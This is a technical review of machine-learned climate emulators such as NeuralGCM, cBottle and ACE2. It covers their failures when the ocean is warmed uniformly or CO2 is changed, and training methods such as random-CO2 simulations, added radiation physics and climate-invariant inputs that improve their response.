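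None of the learned models correctly simulates how the tropical overturning responds to a warmer ocean. The overturning weakens by about 1% in AM4 and by 0 to 4% per kelvin in most physics-based models. In cBottle, its northern half strengthens. In NeuralGCM, the main rain belt moves toward the equator. The changes in the emulators imply an impossible net flow of air through the ground at some latitudes.

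### Why cBottle's energy balance implies runaway warming

Let N be the sunlight that the planet absorbs minus the heat that it radiates to space, and let T be the warming. With CO2 fixed, N changes roughly in proportion to T:

N = λ · T

If the surplus goes into an ocean layer with heat capacity C, the ocean warms at the rate C · dT/dt = λT, and the solution is

T(t) = T(0) · exp(λt/C)

When λ is negative, the planet loses more energy as it warms, so any warming fades unless something sustains it. When λ is positive, warming causes further warming; with λ = +1 W/m² per kelvin and an ocean layer 50 m deep, for example, an initial warming would double in less than five years.

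In cBottle, λ is positive because the sunlight reflected to space falls by more than the heat radiated to space increases. Melting sea ice can't be the main cause, since reflected sunlight falls almost everywhere outside the deep tropics. The prescribed SST prevents runaway warming in Zhang's experiment, but the fault would become serious if cBottle were coupled to an ocean that could respond. In ACE2, λ has the right sign but is too weak. Dividing by the warming of the air instead of the SST reduces this error, because ACE2's air also warms too little.

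Zhang then warmed only patches of the ocean in cBottle, and the planet lost energy, as it should. If a model responded linearly, the effects of patches that together cover the whole ocean would add up to the effect of warming all of it. cBottle's response must therefore be nonlinear, unless the patches left out a region where warming has the opposite effect. A warm patch resembles an El Niño, and cBottle's training data included dozens of years with such patches but no example of an ocean that was 2 K warmer everywhere. Tests on regional anomalies are therefore not enough, because a model can respond sensibly to them and still get the sign of the global energy balance wrong when the whole ocean warms.

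### The AIMIP models with an ocean 2 and 4 K warmer

For AIMIP, Henn and colleagues asked each group to repeat its runs from 1978 to 2024 with SST raised by 2 K and by 4 K. Their reference was GFDL-CM4 at +4 K. It uses the same atmosphere model, AM4, as the other study's reference, so the two references are not independent.

The eight models performed similarly well on average climate and on the response to El Niño, but their responses to a warmer ocean varied widely. The table also lists the input each network received in place of SST over land, where there is none.

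| Model | Air over the sea | Land | Values in place of SST over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Warms about as much as the SST | Warms more than the sea | Learned values for land and ice |
| DLESyM | Warms about as much as the SST | Warms more than the sea | Interpolated from the oceans on either side, and raised with them |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Warms | Warms, but no more than the sea | Average SST, not raised |
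| cBottle-1.3 | Warms too little | Cools | 290 K everywhere, not raised |
| MD-1.5 | Warms too little | Cools | Average SST, not raised, with a map of the missing cells |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Warms too little | Cools | The model's own land temperature |

Filling the gaps with a fixed value could plausibly cause errors, but the table doesn't support this as the main explanation. When the modeler adds 4 K to the sea and nothing to the land, the network receives a map with a step at every coastline that no training example contained, and the unchanged land values may pull its prediction toward the unchanged climate. However, land warms in the ArchesWeather models and cools in cBottle-1.3, although all of them received fixed values. NeuralGCM-HRD and ACE2.1-ERA5 both avoid filling, and they are at opposite ends of the table. Henn and colleagues also conclude that something else must play a role, such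 as how sensitive each architecture is to changes in its input at the largest scales.

The evidence for DLESyM is weaker because its atmosphere network receives interpolated SST over the continents. The network also receives a map of land and sea, which makes it less likely to use those values but doesn't prevent it. In the warm runs, the interpolated values were also 2 or 4 K higher. If the network uses them even a little, some of its land warming comes directly from the input. Repeating the run with the land values unchanged would settle this with little effort.

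ACE2.1-ERA5 cools the land when the sea warms even though it has no CO2 input, so confusion between the effects of CO2 and SST can't be the whole cause. That confusion might still keep the original ACE2 too cool in runs with fixed CO2, because that model receives CO2 and learned to associate much of the past warming with it.

The three models whose land cools, each from a different group, also missed most of the recent warming over land in the historical test. If the two results were unrelated, the same three of the six groups would fail both tests by chance one time in 20. This suggests a link but doesn't prove one, and a link is plausible because the land has to respond to a warmer sea in both tests. A weak trend in the historical run is thus a useful early sign of trouble. A realistic trend is weaker evidence that a model will respond well, since the ArchesWeather models captured the recent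 warming but lack the extra warming over land here.

### NeuralGCM from 1 to 4 K

NeuralGCM did best in both comparisons, so the limits of its good performance matter. For each amount of warming, Chen and colleagues did three runs of the version with rainfall covering 1979 to 2014, with SST varying as observed, and 20 one-year runs with average SST.

| Model and runs | Ocean warming | Air warming per kelvin of SST | More rain per kelvin of SST |
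|---|---|---|---|
| Seven physics-based models | 4 K | 1.05 K | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 1 K | 1.01 K | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 2 K | 0.94 K | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 4 K | 0.89 K | 3.7% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 2 K | 0.97 K | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 4 K | 0.75 K | 4.1% |

Physics-based models respond roughly in proportion to the change in SST, but NeuralGCM's response weakens as the ocean warms. In the 36-year runs, the first 2 K of ocean warming raises the air temperature by about 1.9 K and the next 2 K by only about 1.1 K. Year-to-year changes in SST rarely exceed 2 K in most regions, so the training data contain few examples of larger changes. Earlier tests by NeuralGCM's developers showed a similar limit, as the model responded realistically to 1 and 2 K of warming but departed from physics-based models at 4 K.

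Chen and colleagues describe the global response as comparable to that of physics-based models. That seems fair at 2 K but generous at 4 K, where the air in the longer runs ends up 1.2 K too cool. The rainfall figures also look better than they are. At 4 K, rain increases by about 5.4% for each degree the air actually warms, compared with 3.3% in the physics-based models. Some of the missing warmth may be due to NeuralGCM having no soil that can dry out and heat up, but that would not obviously explain why the second 2 K of ocean warming heats the air only half as much as the first.

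With a warmer ocean, NeuralGCM wrongly predicts strong cooling in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, although CO2 and ozone, which control the temperature there in reality, have not changed. The stratosphere cooled while the sea warmed in the training data, and NeuralGCM appears to have learned to associate the two. Chen and colleagues traced the heat budget and found that air in the warm runs rises too strongly through this layer and cools as it expands. NeuralGCM's pattern of warming by latitude and height has a correlation of 0.62 with that of the physics-based models up to 100 hPa, and of 0.39 when the stratosphere is included.

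NeuralGCM also fails to reproduce how the mid-latitude jets shift with warming. In the physics-based models, the jets in both hemispheres move toward the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude per kelvin. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet shows no clear shift, and the southern one moves 0.64 degrees toward the equator. Projections of Southern Hemisphere winter storms based on this model would therefore shift them in the wrong direction.

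Zhang credits NeuralGCM's equations of motion for its better response. A different hybrid model gives this some support. The US laboratory PNNL (2026) reports that a climate model with learned clouds and convection responded to a 4 K warmer ocean much as two physics-based models did, despite having no warm climate in its training data. DLESyM, which has no equations of motion, may be a counterexample, though the doubt about its land input applies here too. It also predicts too few variables to check its jet streams or stratosphere.

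### How far to trust the reference

Nobody has observed an ocean that is 4 K warmer, so these experiments can only score models against other models. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive truth for comparison, and that a poor result here may be weak evidence of how useful a model is in the present climate.

How much this matters depends on the variable. The seven physics-based models agree closely on average air temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 K per kelvin, and on rainfall. The models could still share a mistake, but a theory also explains the extra warming over land, and land has warmed faster than the sea. No plausible correction to AM4 would therefore make the continents cool when the sea around them warms.

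AM4 is a less reliable reference high in the tropical atmosphere, because physics-based models have probably overestimated the recent warming there. A learned model that warms somewhat less than AM4 at those heights may be more accurate. But ACE2 and cBottle show almost no increase in warming with height, which is hard to reconcile with the heat released by condensation in rising air.

Models' responses to a warmer ocean are least reliable for clouds. Physics-based models disagree considerably about how much sunlight clouds will reflect in a warmer climate. Over most land, ACE2 reflects more sunlight when the ocean is warmer and AM4 reflects less, and there is no good way to tell which is right. cBottle's result is easier to judge, because its total energy balance implies a climate in which any small warming would grow without limit.

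An emulator trained on a physics-based model can be checked in a warmer climate, because the parent model can run the same experiment. Clark and colleagues did this with the copy of ACE2 trained on SHiELD's historical runs. It also cooled over land when the ocean was 4 K warmer, while SHiELD did not. A version trained on more varied simulations matched SHiELD to within 0.22 K. The error therefore comes from what the network learned, and choosing a different reference would not remove it.

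The other common objection is that uniform warming is artificial. Real oceans warm unevenly, CO2 rises at the same time, and sea ice would not remain unchanged beside water that is 4 K warmer. A model might fail on this odd combination and still handle a realistic scenario, in which SST and CO2 rise together as they did in training. This is a fair defense of an emulator for the next decade or two, but a poor one for longer projections, in which SST and CO2 may no longer rise together in the same way. Because the test leaves CO2 unchanged, passing it also provides no evidence about a model's response to CO2 itself.

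### Colder and older climates

Simulations of the past can be checked, at least approximately, against historical records. In *Deep Learning Atmospheric Models Reliably Simulate Out-of-Sample Land Heat and Cold Wave*, Meng, Hakim and colleagues (2025) ran DLESyM and NeuralGCM 100 times each with observed SST back to 1900. Both models had been trained only on data from about 1980 onward, and the world was about 0.5 °C colder in 1900–1960 than in 1961–2010. The team compared the results with HiRAM, a physics-based model, and with a twentieth-century reanalysis that draws on surface pressure observations.

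In all three models, year-to-year changes in the global frequency of heat waves had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.74 with the reanalysis, and changes in the frequency of cold waves had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.84. The learned models were as good as HiRAM by this measure. All three models did poorly in North Asia and parts of North America between 1940 and 1960, which suggests that the cause is poor SST data or an input that none of them receives, such as changes in the land surface.

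This is a weaker test of climate change than it sounds, because Meng and colleagues set the heat-wave threshold separately for each model and each period. They count a heat wave when at least three days in a row are among the hottest tenth for the time of year, so a model with entirely the wrong average temperature could pass. This definition makes a tenth of all days hot, and the number of heat waves therefore depends on how those days cluster. If a hot day is followed by another 60% of the time, about 6.5% of days belong to heat waves, and at 70% the figure is 7.8%. DLESyM has too many heat waves and cold waves because its temperatures persist too long from day to day.

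A smaller comparison by Meng and colleagues does include the shift in average temperature. It expressed daily measurements from six capital cities relative to 1980–2010. For December to February in 1900–1960, NeuralGCM closely matched the coldest days in Helsinki, Paris, Washington and Sydney, sometimes better than HiRAM. In Cairo and Mexico City, both learned models had too many extremes. These results are encouraging for a climate half a degree colder, but an ocean 4 K warmer is a far larger change in the opposite direction.

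Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested ocean emulators on the climate of 6,000 years ago, when Earth's slightly different orbit changed how sunlight was spread over the seasons. Each emulator predicts temperature and salinity from the surface to the deep sea one month ahead, given the wind, the heat entering the surface and the sunlight. Subel and Zanna trained one on about 290 years of a physics-based simulation of the preindustrial climate, then gave it the winds, heat and sunlight from the same physics-based model's simulation of the older climate. The ocean in that second simulation is the reference for judging the emulator's predictions.

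The emulator wasn't trained on the older climate, but in any region at most 0.01% of that climate's temperatures and salinities lie outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with rising CO2. Out-of-range values therefore can't explain a failure on the older climate.

The emulator largely reproduced the pattern of change near the surface. Its predicted change in the seasonal cycle of the upper Pacific had a correlation of 0.87 with the correct change, but was only about two-thirds as strong. Below 200 m, its average response bore almost no resemblance to the correct one, mainly because it failed to reproduce a slow cooling of whole ocean basins. That cooling accumulates from tiny monthly changes, as do the slow wind cycles and the warming trend that atmosphere models fail to reproduce.

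Some of the emulator's success came from its inputs. Subel and Zanna trained a second network on only the wind, heat and sunlight, without the state of the ocean. For the average temperature change in the tropical Pacific, its correlation was 0.77, higher than the emulator's 0.64, although it recovered less of the strength and depth of the response. For the change in the seasonal cycle, its correlation was only 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something there about how the ocean behaves.

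The response to the older climate also varied between stages of training, and the ordinary error score did not predict it. In the emulator trained on the preindustrial climate, the response got worse late in training.

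## Methods for making models respond correctly to a changed climate

The models that fail these warming tests were trained on a record in which the ocean and CO2 changed together. In simulations, modelers can set the two independently to produce training data for combinations missing from the record. Other methods change the model, by adding known physics or choosing inputs that vary less between climates.

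### Training on simulated warmer climates

Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, trained ACE2 on SHiELD simulations with one, two and four times the 1997 CO2 concentration of 363 ppm, using 40 years from each climate. They coupled both models to a slab ocean, whose surface temperature Tₛ follows

ρ · c · h · dTₛ/dt = F + Q

Here ρ and c are the density and heat capacity of water, h is the depth of the layer, F is the net energy entering it from above, and Q is a fixed term for the heat that currents carry. A layer 50 m deep with a surplus of 5 W/m² warms by about 0.8 K in a year. The sea temperature therefore depends on the network's predicted energy flows.

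The main test was a climate with three times the CO2, which the training data did not contain. ACE2-SOM reproduced it well. Its error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a coarser, four-degree version of SHiELD, which uses 25 times as much energy to run. Its error in the pattern of warming from today's climate was 25% smaller. The advantage is smaller here because the coarse model's errors are similar in both climates and mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The heaviest rainfall in ACE2-SOM increased by about 6% per kelvin of warming, as in SHiELD. Zhang notes that land warms more than the sea in ACE2-SOM, unlike in the ACE2 trained on ERA5.

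The tripled-CO2 test only required the network to interpolate, since tripling lies between doubling and quadrupling, and the simulated climate had fully adjusted to its CO2. A run in which CO2 rose by 2% a year for 70 years was a harder test. Near the surface, ACE2-SOM followed SHiELD closely. In the stratosphere, temperature and moisture jumped in the simulated years 2049 and 2072. Both were accurate midway through the run, when CO2 passed the doubled level from the training data. By chance, the stratosphere in the doubled-CO2 training runs was slightly moister than in the other two climates. Clark and colleagues suspect that the network learned the typical stratosphere for each CO2 level instead of how the stratosphere changes over six hours.

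This explanation also fits the sudden jump to the final climate after an abrupt quadrupling of CO2. The jump violated conservation of energy, because the air warmed and moistened much faster than the incoming energy allowed. The slab ocean warmed at a realistic rate, but only because several errors cancelled. One error was that the sea surface emitted 5 to 10 W/m² too much heat radiation. The sea would have had to be 0.9 to 1.7 K warmer than in SHiELD to emit that much extra radiation, but it was never that much warmer.

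In a simpler experiment that isolates the fault, Clark and colleagues held the atmosphere and surface fixed and changed only the CO2 given to the network. The heat radiation that the surface emits depends on its temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but in ACE2-SOM it changed. Training on the run with gradually rising CO2 did not fix this fault or the jump, even though that run covers many more CO2 levels. The ocean still warmed as CO2 rose, so the network still could not separate their effects using the data.

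### Varying sea surface temperature and CO2 independently

In June 2026, Clark and colleagues described simulations designed to break this link. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, after three months of spin-up. In every run, SST followed the same average annual cycle, with a uniform warming of 1 K per year added on top. Every 30 days, they drew a new CO2 concentration at random:

X = 2ⁿ · X₀

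where n is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. The central value X₀ was 363 ppm in three of the runs, twice that in three others and four times that in the rest. With X₀ = 363 ppm, a draw of n = −1.5 gives 128 ppm and n = 1.2 gives 835 ppm. Over all nine runs, the possible values extend from 91 to about 5,800 ppm. Clark and colleagues drew the exponent, not the concentration, because each doubling of CO2 has roughly the same effect on radiation. They chose 30 days mainly to give the stratosphere time to adjust to each new value.

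The two-input example T = αS + βC shows why such data help. In the historical record, weights of 0.3 on SST and 0.7 on CO2 fit as well as the true weights of 1 and 0. In a simulation with an ocean 4 K warmer and CO2 one unit lower, the air warms by 4 K, but the wrong weights predict only 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 K. This 3.5 K error is large enough that training on the simulation would correct the weights.

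Clark and colleagues trained a model called ACE2S-SHiELD+ on 90 simulated years, fewer than the 120 used for ACE2-SOM or the 132 used for ACE2-SHiELD. A third of the 90 years came from a historical run with observed SST, a third from the settled climates with one, two and four times the CO2, and a third from six of the nine random-CO2 runs. They used parts of the other three runs for validation and testing. SHiELD simulates about 11 years a day, so running all nine random-CO2 simulations one after another would take only about four days.

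In the test with an ocean 4 K warmer and historical CO2, the model's map of average warming typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 K. Its changes in upper winds, extreme rainfall and radiation to space also closely matched SHiELD's. The model passed the fixed-CO2 test too, near the surface and in the stratosphere. It was about as good as the two older models at the tasks they did well.

These results are strong, but the 4 K test was no longer much of an extrapolation, because the random-CO2 runs include uniform ocean warming of up to 5 K, at CO2 concentrations both above and below today's. Real oceans warm unevenly, and the training data contain only a few patterns of large warming, all from the slab ocean. A test with a strong warming pattern absent from the training runs would be more informative.

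For the abrupt quadrupling of CO2, Clark and colleagues averaged 36 runs of 90 days, each starting in a different month. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cooled from about 222.5 to 215 K over some 60 days, while the lower atmosphere warmed slowly with the sea. ACE2-SOM's stratosphere finished cooling in less than 15 days. ACE2S-SHiELD+ matched SHiELD's timing at every level and reproduced the modest drop in rainfall. Over most oceans, SHiELD's clouds thinned within days and reflected less sunlight. ACE2S-SHiELD+ predicted this change in reflected sunlight correctly, although clouds are not among its variables. In a single ten-year run, it settled into the right climate.

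To find out what made the difference, Clark and colleagues trained versions without the random-CO2 data, without a new energy constraint, and without either. The versions without random-CO2 data had the same number of training years, with more of the other two kinds of simulation. The constraint adds the same temperature correction everywhere at each step:

δT = [Δt · (F + H₀) − ΔE] / C

where F is the net energy entering the atmosphere, ΔE is the predicted change in its energy, and C, about 10 million joules per square meter, is the energy needed to warm the whole air column by 1 K. (H₀ allows for an imbalance in SHiELD itself.) If the predicted atmosphere gains 5 W/m² more than it receives, the corrector cools it by about 0.01 K every six hours.

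| Random-CO2 data | Energy constraint | Response to an abrupt quadrupling of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Slower than in ACE2-SOM, but still too fast |
| No | Yes | Slower again, but still too fast, with the wrong climate after ten years |
| Yes | No | Close to SHiELD, with energy nearly balanced |
| Yes | Yes | Close to SHiELD |

The training data mattered much more than the constraint. A model trained on the random-CO2 runs came close to conserving energy without the constraint, and the constraint could not make up for missing data. The constraint forces changes in the atmosphere's energy to match the predicted energy flows at the top and bottom, but those predictions can be wrong. It also spreads the correction evenly over the globe, regardless of where the error arose. Clark and colleagues trained only two copies of each version, which was enough to detect the large effect of the data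 but not any small benefit from the constraint.

A correct response to forcing does not guarantee stability, since this model changed state in year 506 of one of its 1,000-year runs. It is also slightly less accurate near sea ice than the model trained only on historical simulations, perhaps because its training data contain little variation in the ice.

Training on random sea surface temperatures (SSTs) might help in the same way as training on random CO2. Gavin Schmidt reports that some results at a workshop in autumn 2026 suggested this. Near-random, finely varying SSTs may help an emulator learn what drives air temperature, even though such oceans could not exist. Sudden changes in SST would make persistence a poor forecast, so training would penalize an emulator for relying on it. Modelers would have to run physics-based models in unusual ways to produce the data, which Schmidt considers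 feasible.

### Adding physics

Another way to make a network respond to CO2 is to calculate the effect of CO2 on the air with known equations and let the network predict the rest. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a version of ACE that has no CO2 input. That version was trained on 40 simulated years from EAMv2, a US physics-based atmosphere model run with greenhouse gases fixed at 2010 levels and the same annual cycle of SST every year.

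At each six-hour step, RRTMG, a standard radiation code, calculates how fast each layer of air heats or cools, first with the 2010 CO2 concentration of 388 ppm and then with the new concentration. The difference is added to the temperatures that the network receives. For quadrupled CO2, the difference is roughly 0.1 K per day in the lower atmosphere, much less than the changes that passing storms cause. The network therefore receives temperatures well within the range of its training data and needs no information about the change in CO2.

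Mahesh and colleagues argue that today's weather contains enough information for this task. Extra CO2 reduces rainfall within about a week, through processes that operate every day in the present climate. An idealized test makes the expected change easy to calculate. If the lower atmosphere heats by h kelvin per day and the stratosphere cools at the same rate, the air column gains

ΔR = c_p · (Δp/g) · h ≈ 84 · h W/m²

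where c_p is the heat capacity of air, g is gravity and Δp is the pressure thickness left after the cooling above cancels part of the heating. For h = 0.1, the gain is 8.4 W/m². With SST fixed, the surface must pass that much less heat to the air. In EAMv2, evaporation accounts for 81% of that transfer, so it should fall by 6.8 W/m², and rainfall with it. That is about 0.24 mm per day, or 8%.

The standard ACE failed this test and the CO2 test. It predicts rain at each point from information about the whole globe, and no state in its training data was slightly warmer everywhere. Mahesh and colleagues then changed the design so that rain in each grid cell depends on the column of air there and in the eight cells around it. With the same training data, this version correctly predicted the sign and size of the change in global rainfall at CO2 levels from half to eight times the 2010 level. It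 was less accurate about where the change occurred, and predicted too little extra rain over land.

This is good evidence that design matters, and that a network can learn some responses to CO2 from a climate in which CO2 never varied. But the runs lasted only a month with fixed SST, and the heating calculation assumed clear skies because this ACE does not predict clouds separately. Mahesh and colleagues also had to add a formula that makes the stratospheric heating or cooling fade over time. Clark and colleagues note that the method has not been shown to work in long runs with an ocean that can respond. The method also leaves out the rapid thinning of clouds that Clark and colleagues' emulator reproduced.

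The radiation code is slow as well. Each step needs two calls to it, which take about eight seconds each on an ordinary processor, while the network takes 0.35 seconds on a graphics processor. Simulating a year would take over six and a half hours with the radiation code, compared with about nine minutes for the network alone. A radiation code written for graphics processors could shorten this considerably.

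NeuralGCM keeps a different part of the physics, the equations of motion. When the ocean was warmer, these equations kept the model's winds consistent with its temperatures but did not prevent false cooling of the stratosphere. Combining a solver for these equations with a radiation code might help, since NeuralGCM's radiative heating is learned. However, a network trained on the real atmosphere has already learned the effects of radiation, so adding a full radiation code would count them twice. Mahesh and colleagues avoided this by adding only the difference in radiative effect between two CO2 levels.

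### Inputs that stay within the trained range

In a warmer climate, some of a network's inputs fall outside the range of its training data, but choosing different variables can reduce the problem. The clearest example is specific humidity, the mass of water vapor in a kilogram of air. At 1000 hPa, air at 27 °C can hold about 22.5 g/kg. If this is the warmest air in the training data, no training example near the surface exceeds that limit, and typical sea air, at 80% of the limit, contains 18.0 g/kg.

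If the same air warms by 4 K, to 31 °C, it can hold about 28.4 g/kg of vapor, and 80% of that is 22.8 g/kg. Ordinary sea air then has more vapor than anything in the training data. Relative humidity, the ratio of the vapor present to the maximum possible, is 80% in both climates. It also measures more directly how close the air is to forming cloud.

Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, applied this idea to networks that calculate how storms, turbulence and radiation heat and moisten a column of air, much like the learned part of a hybrid model. They transformed three inputs:

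- Relative humidity replaced specific humidity.
- Buoyancy replaced temperature. It measures how much lighter a parcel of air rising from the surface would be than the air around it. If the parcel and its surroundings both warm by 6 K at some height, their difference stays about the same.
- The third input, the heat that evaporation carries from the surface, was divided by how far the air near the surface is from saturation. What remains depends mainly on the wind, which changes less with warming.

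The networks were trained on a simulated ocean-covered planet and tested on the same planet with a surface 8 K warmer. The table gives the mean squared error in W²/m⁴.

| Training climate and inputs | Error in the colder climate | Error in the warmer climate |
|---|---|---|
| Colder, linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Colder, neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Colder, neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |
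| Warmer, neural network, original inputs | 386 | 362 |

With the original inputs, the network's error grew nearly thirteenfold in the warmer climate, and the network did much worse than a linear regression. With transformed inputs, its error was only 17% higher than that of a network trained in the warmer climate. Most of the improvement came from using relative humidity as an input, which by itself reduced the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten.

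The transformations helped less when the planet changed in other ways. With transformed inputs, a network trained on the colder ocean planet and tested on one with continents had an error of 297, compared with 1,098 for the original inputs and 242 for a linear regression. In the reverse direction, the transformed inputs raised the error from 247 to 312. The evaporation formula in particular works less well over land, where dry soil can limit evaporation.

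Choosing such variables by hand takes expertise and much trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) uses a neural network to find them. One part of the network compresses each column of air into a few numbers per level, and training penalizes differences between the distributions of most of these numbers in the present climate and in one 4 K warmer. A second part predicts the effects of clouds and turbulence from the matched numbers. This part is trained on those effects only in the present climate, so the method needs data on the state of the warmer atmosphere but not on the effects of clouds and turbulence in it.

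Networks with the original inputs explained 72% of the variation in the present climate and 26% in the warmer one. The figures were 72% and 46% with relative humidity and buoyancy, and 75% and 53% with the learned variables. The learned variables did best on average, but results with the hand-chosen ones varied less between training runs. Even with the learned variables, the networks lost much of their accuracy in the warmer climate, so calling these variables invariant somewhat overstates the result.

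Both groups tested a single calculation at a time. Because short-range skill is a poor guide to long runs, their results don't show that a hybrid model with these inputs would stay stable or reach the right climate. The method also addresses only inputs that go outside the range of the training data. It can't reveal the effect of a gas that isn't among the network's inputs, or separate the effects of two inputs that always changed together.

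### Combining simulations with observations

Simulations include warm climates that observations lack, but they also contain the simulator's errors. One compromise is to train a model on simulations first and then briefly on observations. It is hard to correct the model's present climate this way without overwriting the response to warming it learned from the simulations, and there are no observations from a warmer world to check the result against.

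Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, avoided this problem by using a second climate model in place of real-world data. Their emulator turns random noise into a plausible day of weather, given the date and the year's global average temperature. They first trained it on past and future climates from MPI-ESM1-2-LR, a coarse model whose heaviest rain is too weak. They then fine-tuned it on one simulation of 1950 to 2015 from CESM-HR, a much finer model with heavier rain. Fine-tuning took 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 for the initial training, and each step changed the weights a tenth as much.

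The fine-tuned emulator was tested against CESM-HR's simulation of 2080 to 2100, which is over 3 °C warmer than its historical period. It matched the frequency of heavy rain over land, including amounts greater than any in the historical simulation. In the tropics, the wettest day of the year became 3% wetter per kelvin of warming in the coarse model, 6.6% in CESM-HR and 7.7% in the fine-tuned emulator. Fine-tuning on historical data therefore corrected most of the error in the response to warming, but left the response slightly too strong.

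The method didn't correct the spatial pattern of how extreme rain responds to warming. That pattern still came mostly from the coarse model, so the choice of coarse model matters a great deal. Random speckle also made the extremes at single grid cells up to 10% too high or too low, but averaging over a region reduces this error.

Bouabid and colleagues then fine-tuned the emulator on ERA5 instead. Rainfall on the wettest tropical day increased by 11.1% per kelvin of warming, and rainfall that had occurred once every ten years on average became twice as frequent with 2 °C of warming. Many of the projected increases are at or above the upper end of the range from current climate models. This could mean that those models underestimate future extremes. But the exact figures are uncertain, because the emulator overshot by about a sixth when checked against CESM-HR and because rainfall trends in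 ERA5 are themselves uncertain.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that a correction learned from the past can still work in a warmer climate. But it doesn't involve a rollout, because the emulator generates each day separately. The modeler also supplies the amount of global warming, so the emulator doesn't have to predict how the atmosphere responds to CO2 or to a warmer sea. For models that step through time, Clark and colleagues leave open whether a fully learned model can be more accurate than physics-based ones in the observed climate and still respond plausibly outside it. Versions of ACE2 trained only on ERA5 are more accurate in the observed climate but don't respond plausibly outside it. McGibbon and colleagues describe these versions' incorrect response to fixed CO2 as a known failure of such training.

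### Errors inherited from the simulator

The main drawback of learning from simulations is that the emulator also learns the simulator's errors. For example, the atmosphere in the SHiELD model gains 1.13 W/m² from no identifiable source. To imitate SHiELD faithfully, Clark and colleagues included the same heating, as the term H₀, in the energy constraint of their emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+.

The emulator is also evaluated against the same simulator, so the 0.22 K error in the 4 K test measures its difference from SHiELD, not from the real effect of a warmer ocean. If SHiELD's clouds respond wrongly to warming, an emulator with no error would reproduce that wrong response. The emulator therefore cannot predict future climate more reliably than SHiELD, but it runs much faster, simulating about 775 years a day on one graphics processor.

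Experts tune the partly empirical formulas for storms and clouds in physics-based models to the past climate, which weakens the argument for these models. Beucler and colleagues call these formulas one of the largest sources of uncertainty in such models. The physics-based model SHiELD needed a newer formula for deep storm clouds before the ACE2-SOM simulations, because the previous one tended to become unstable with more CO2.

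Testing against a simulator is still useful because it can show that a design fails. Mahesh and colleagues propose that every design pass such a test before it is trained on ERA5 and used to study climate change. Their results support this, since the standard ACE reproduced the present climate well but got the rainfall response to CO2 wrong. Passing would not prove that the version trained on ERA5 responds correctly, because ERA5 lacks independent changes in SST and CO2.

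### Aerosols and other untested forcings

The successful tests of ACE2S-SHiELD+ involve only two forcings, CO2 and SST. The random-CO2 method should extend fairly easily to methane and nitrous oxide, because they are well mixed and a single number describes each concentration. Aerosols, small particles from sources such as industry and fires, are harder. They stay in the air only briefly and vary greatly from place to place, so the training simulations would need many different maps of them. Clark and colleagues regard the design of such training data as an open question.

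Some emulators take in aerosols and gases other than CO2. *GCMagicc v1* describes an emulator of the climate model IPSL-CM6A-LR whose inputs are three greenhouse gases, several kinds of aerosol, ozone and sunlight in six wavelength bands. It has no separate input for volcanic eruptions. Its runs to 2100 were stable, but in a high-emissions scenario absent from its training data, it drifted about 2 °C too warm by the end of the century. A version without the ozone input became unstable. Even with an aerosol input, an emulator may respond to aerosols incorrectly. Checking this would require changing aerosols while holding everything else fixed, as in the tests that exposed the errors with CO2.

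Sea ice, soil and ocean currents remain simplified too. ACE2-SOM and ACE2S-SHiELD+ use a fixed annual cycle of sea ice with their slab ocean, so warmer water does not melt the ice. An older study cited by Clark and colleagues found that ignoring the feedback from melting ice and snow reduces high-latitude warming by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. SHiELD used the same fixed ice in these simulations, so comparing the emulator with the simulator could not reveal the missing warming.
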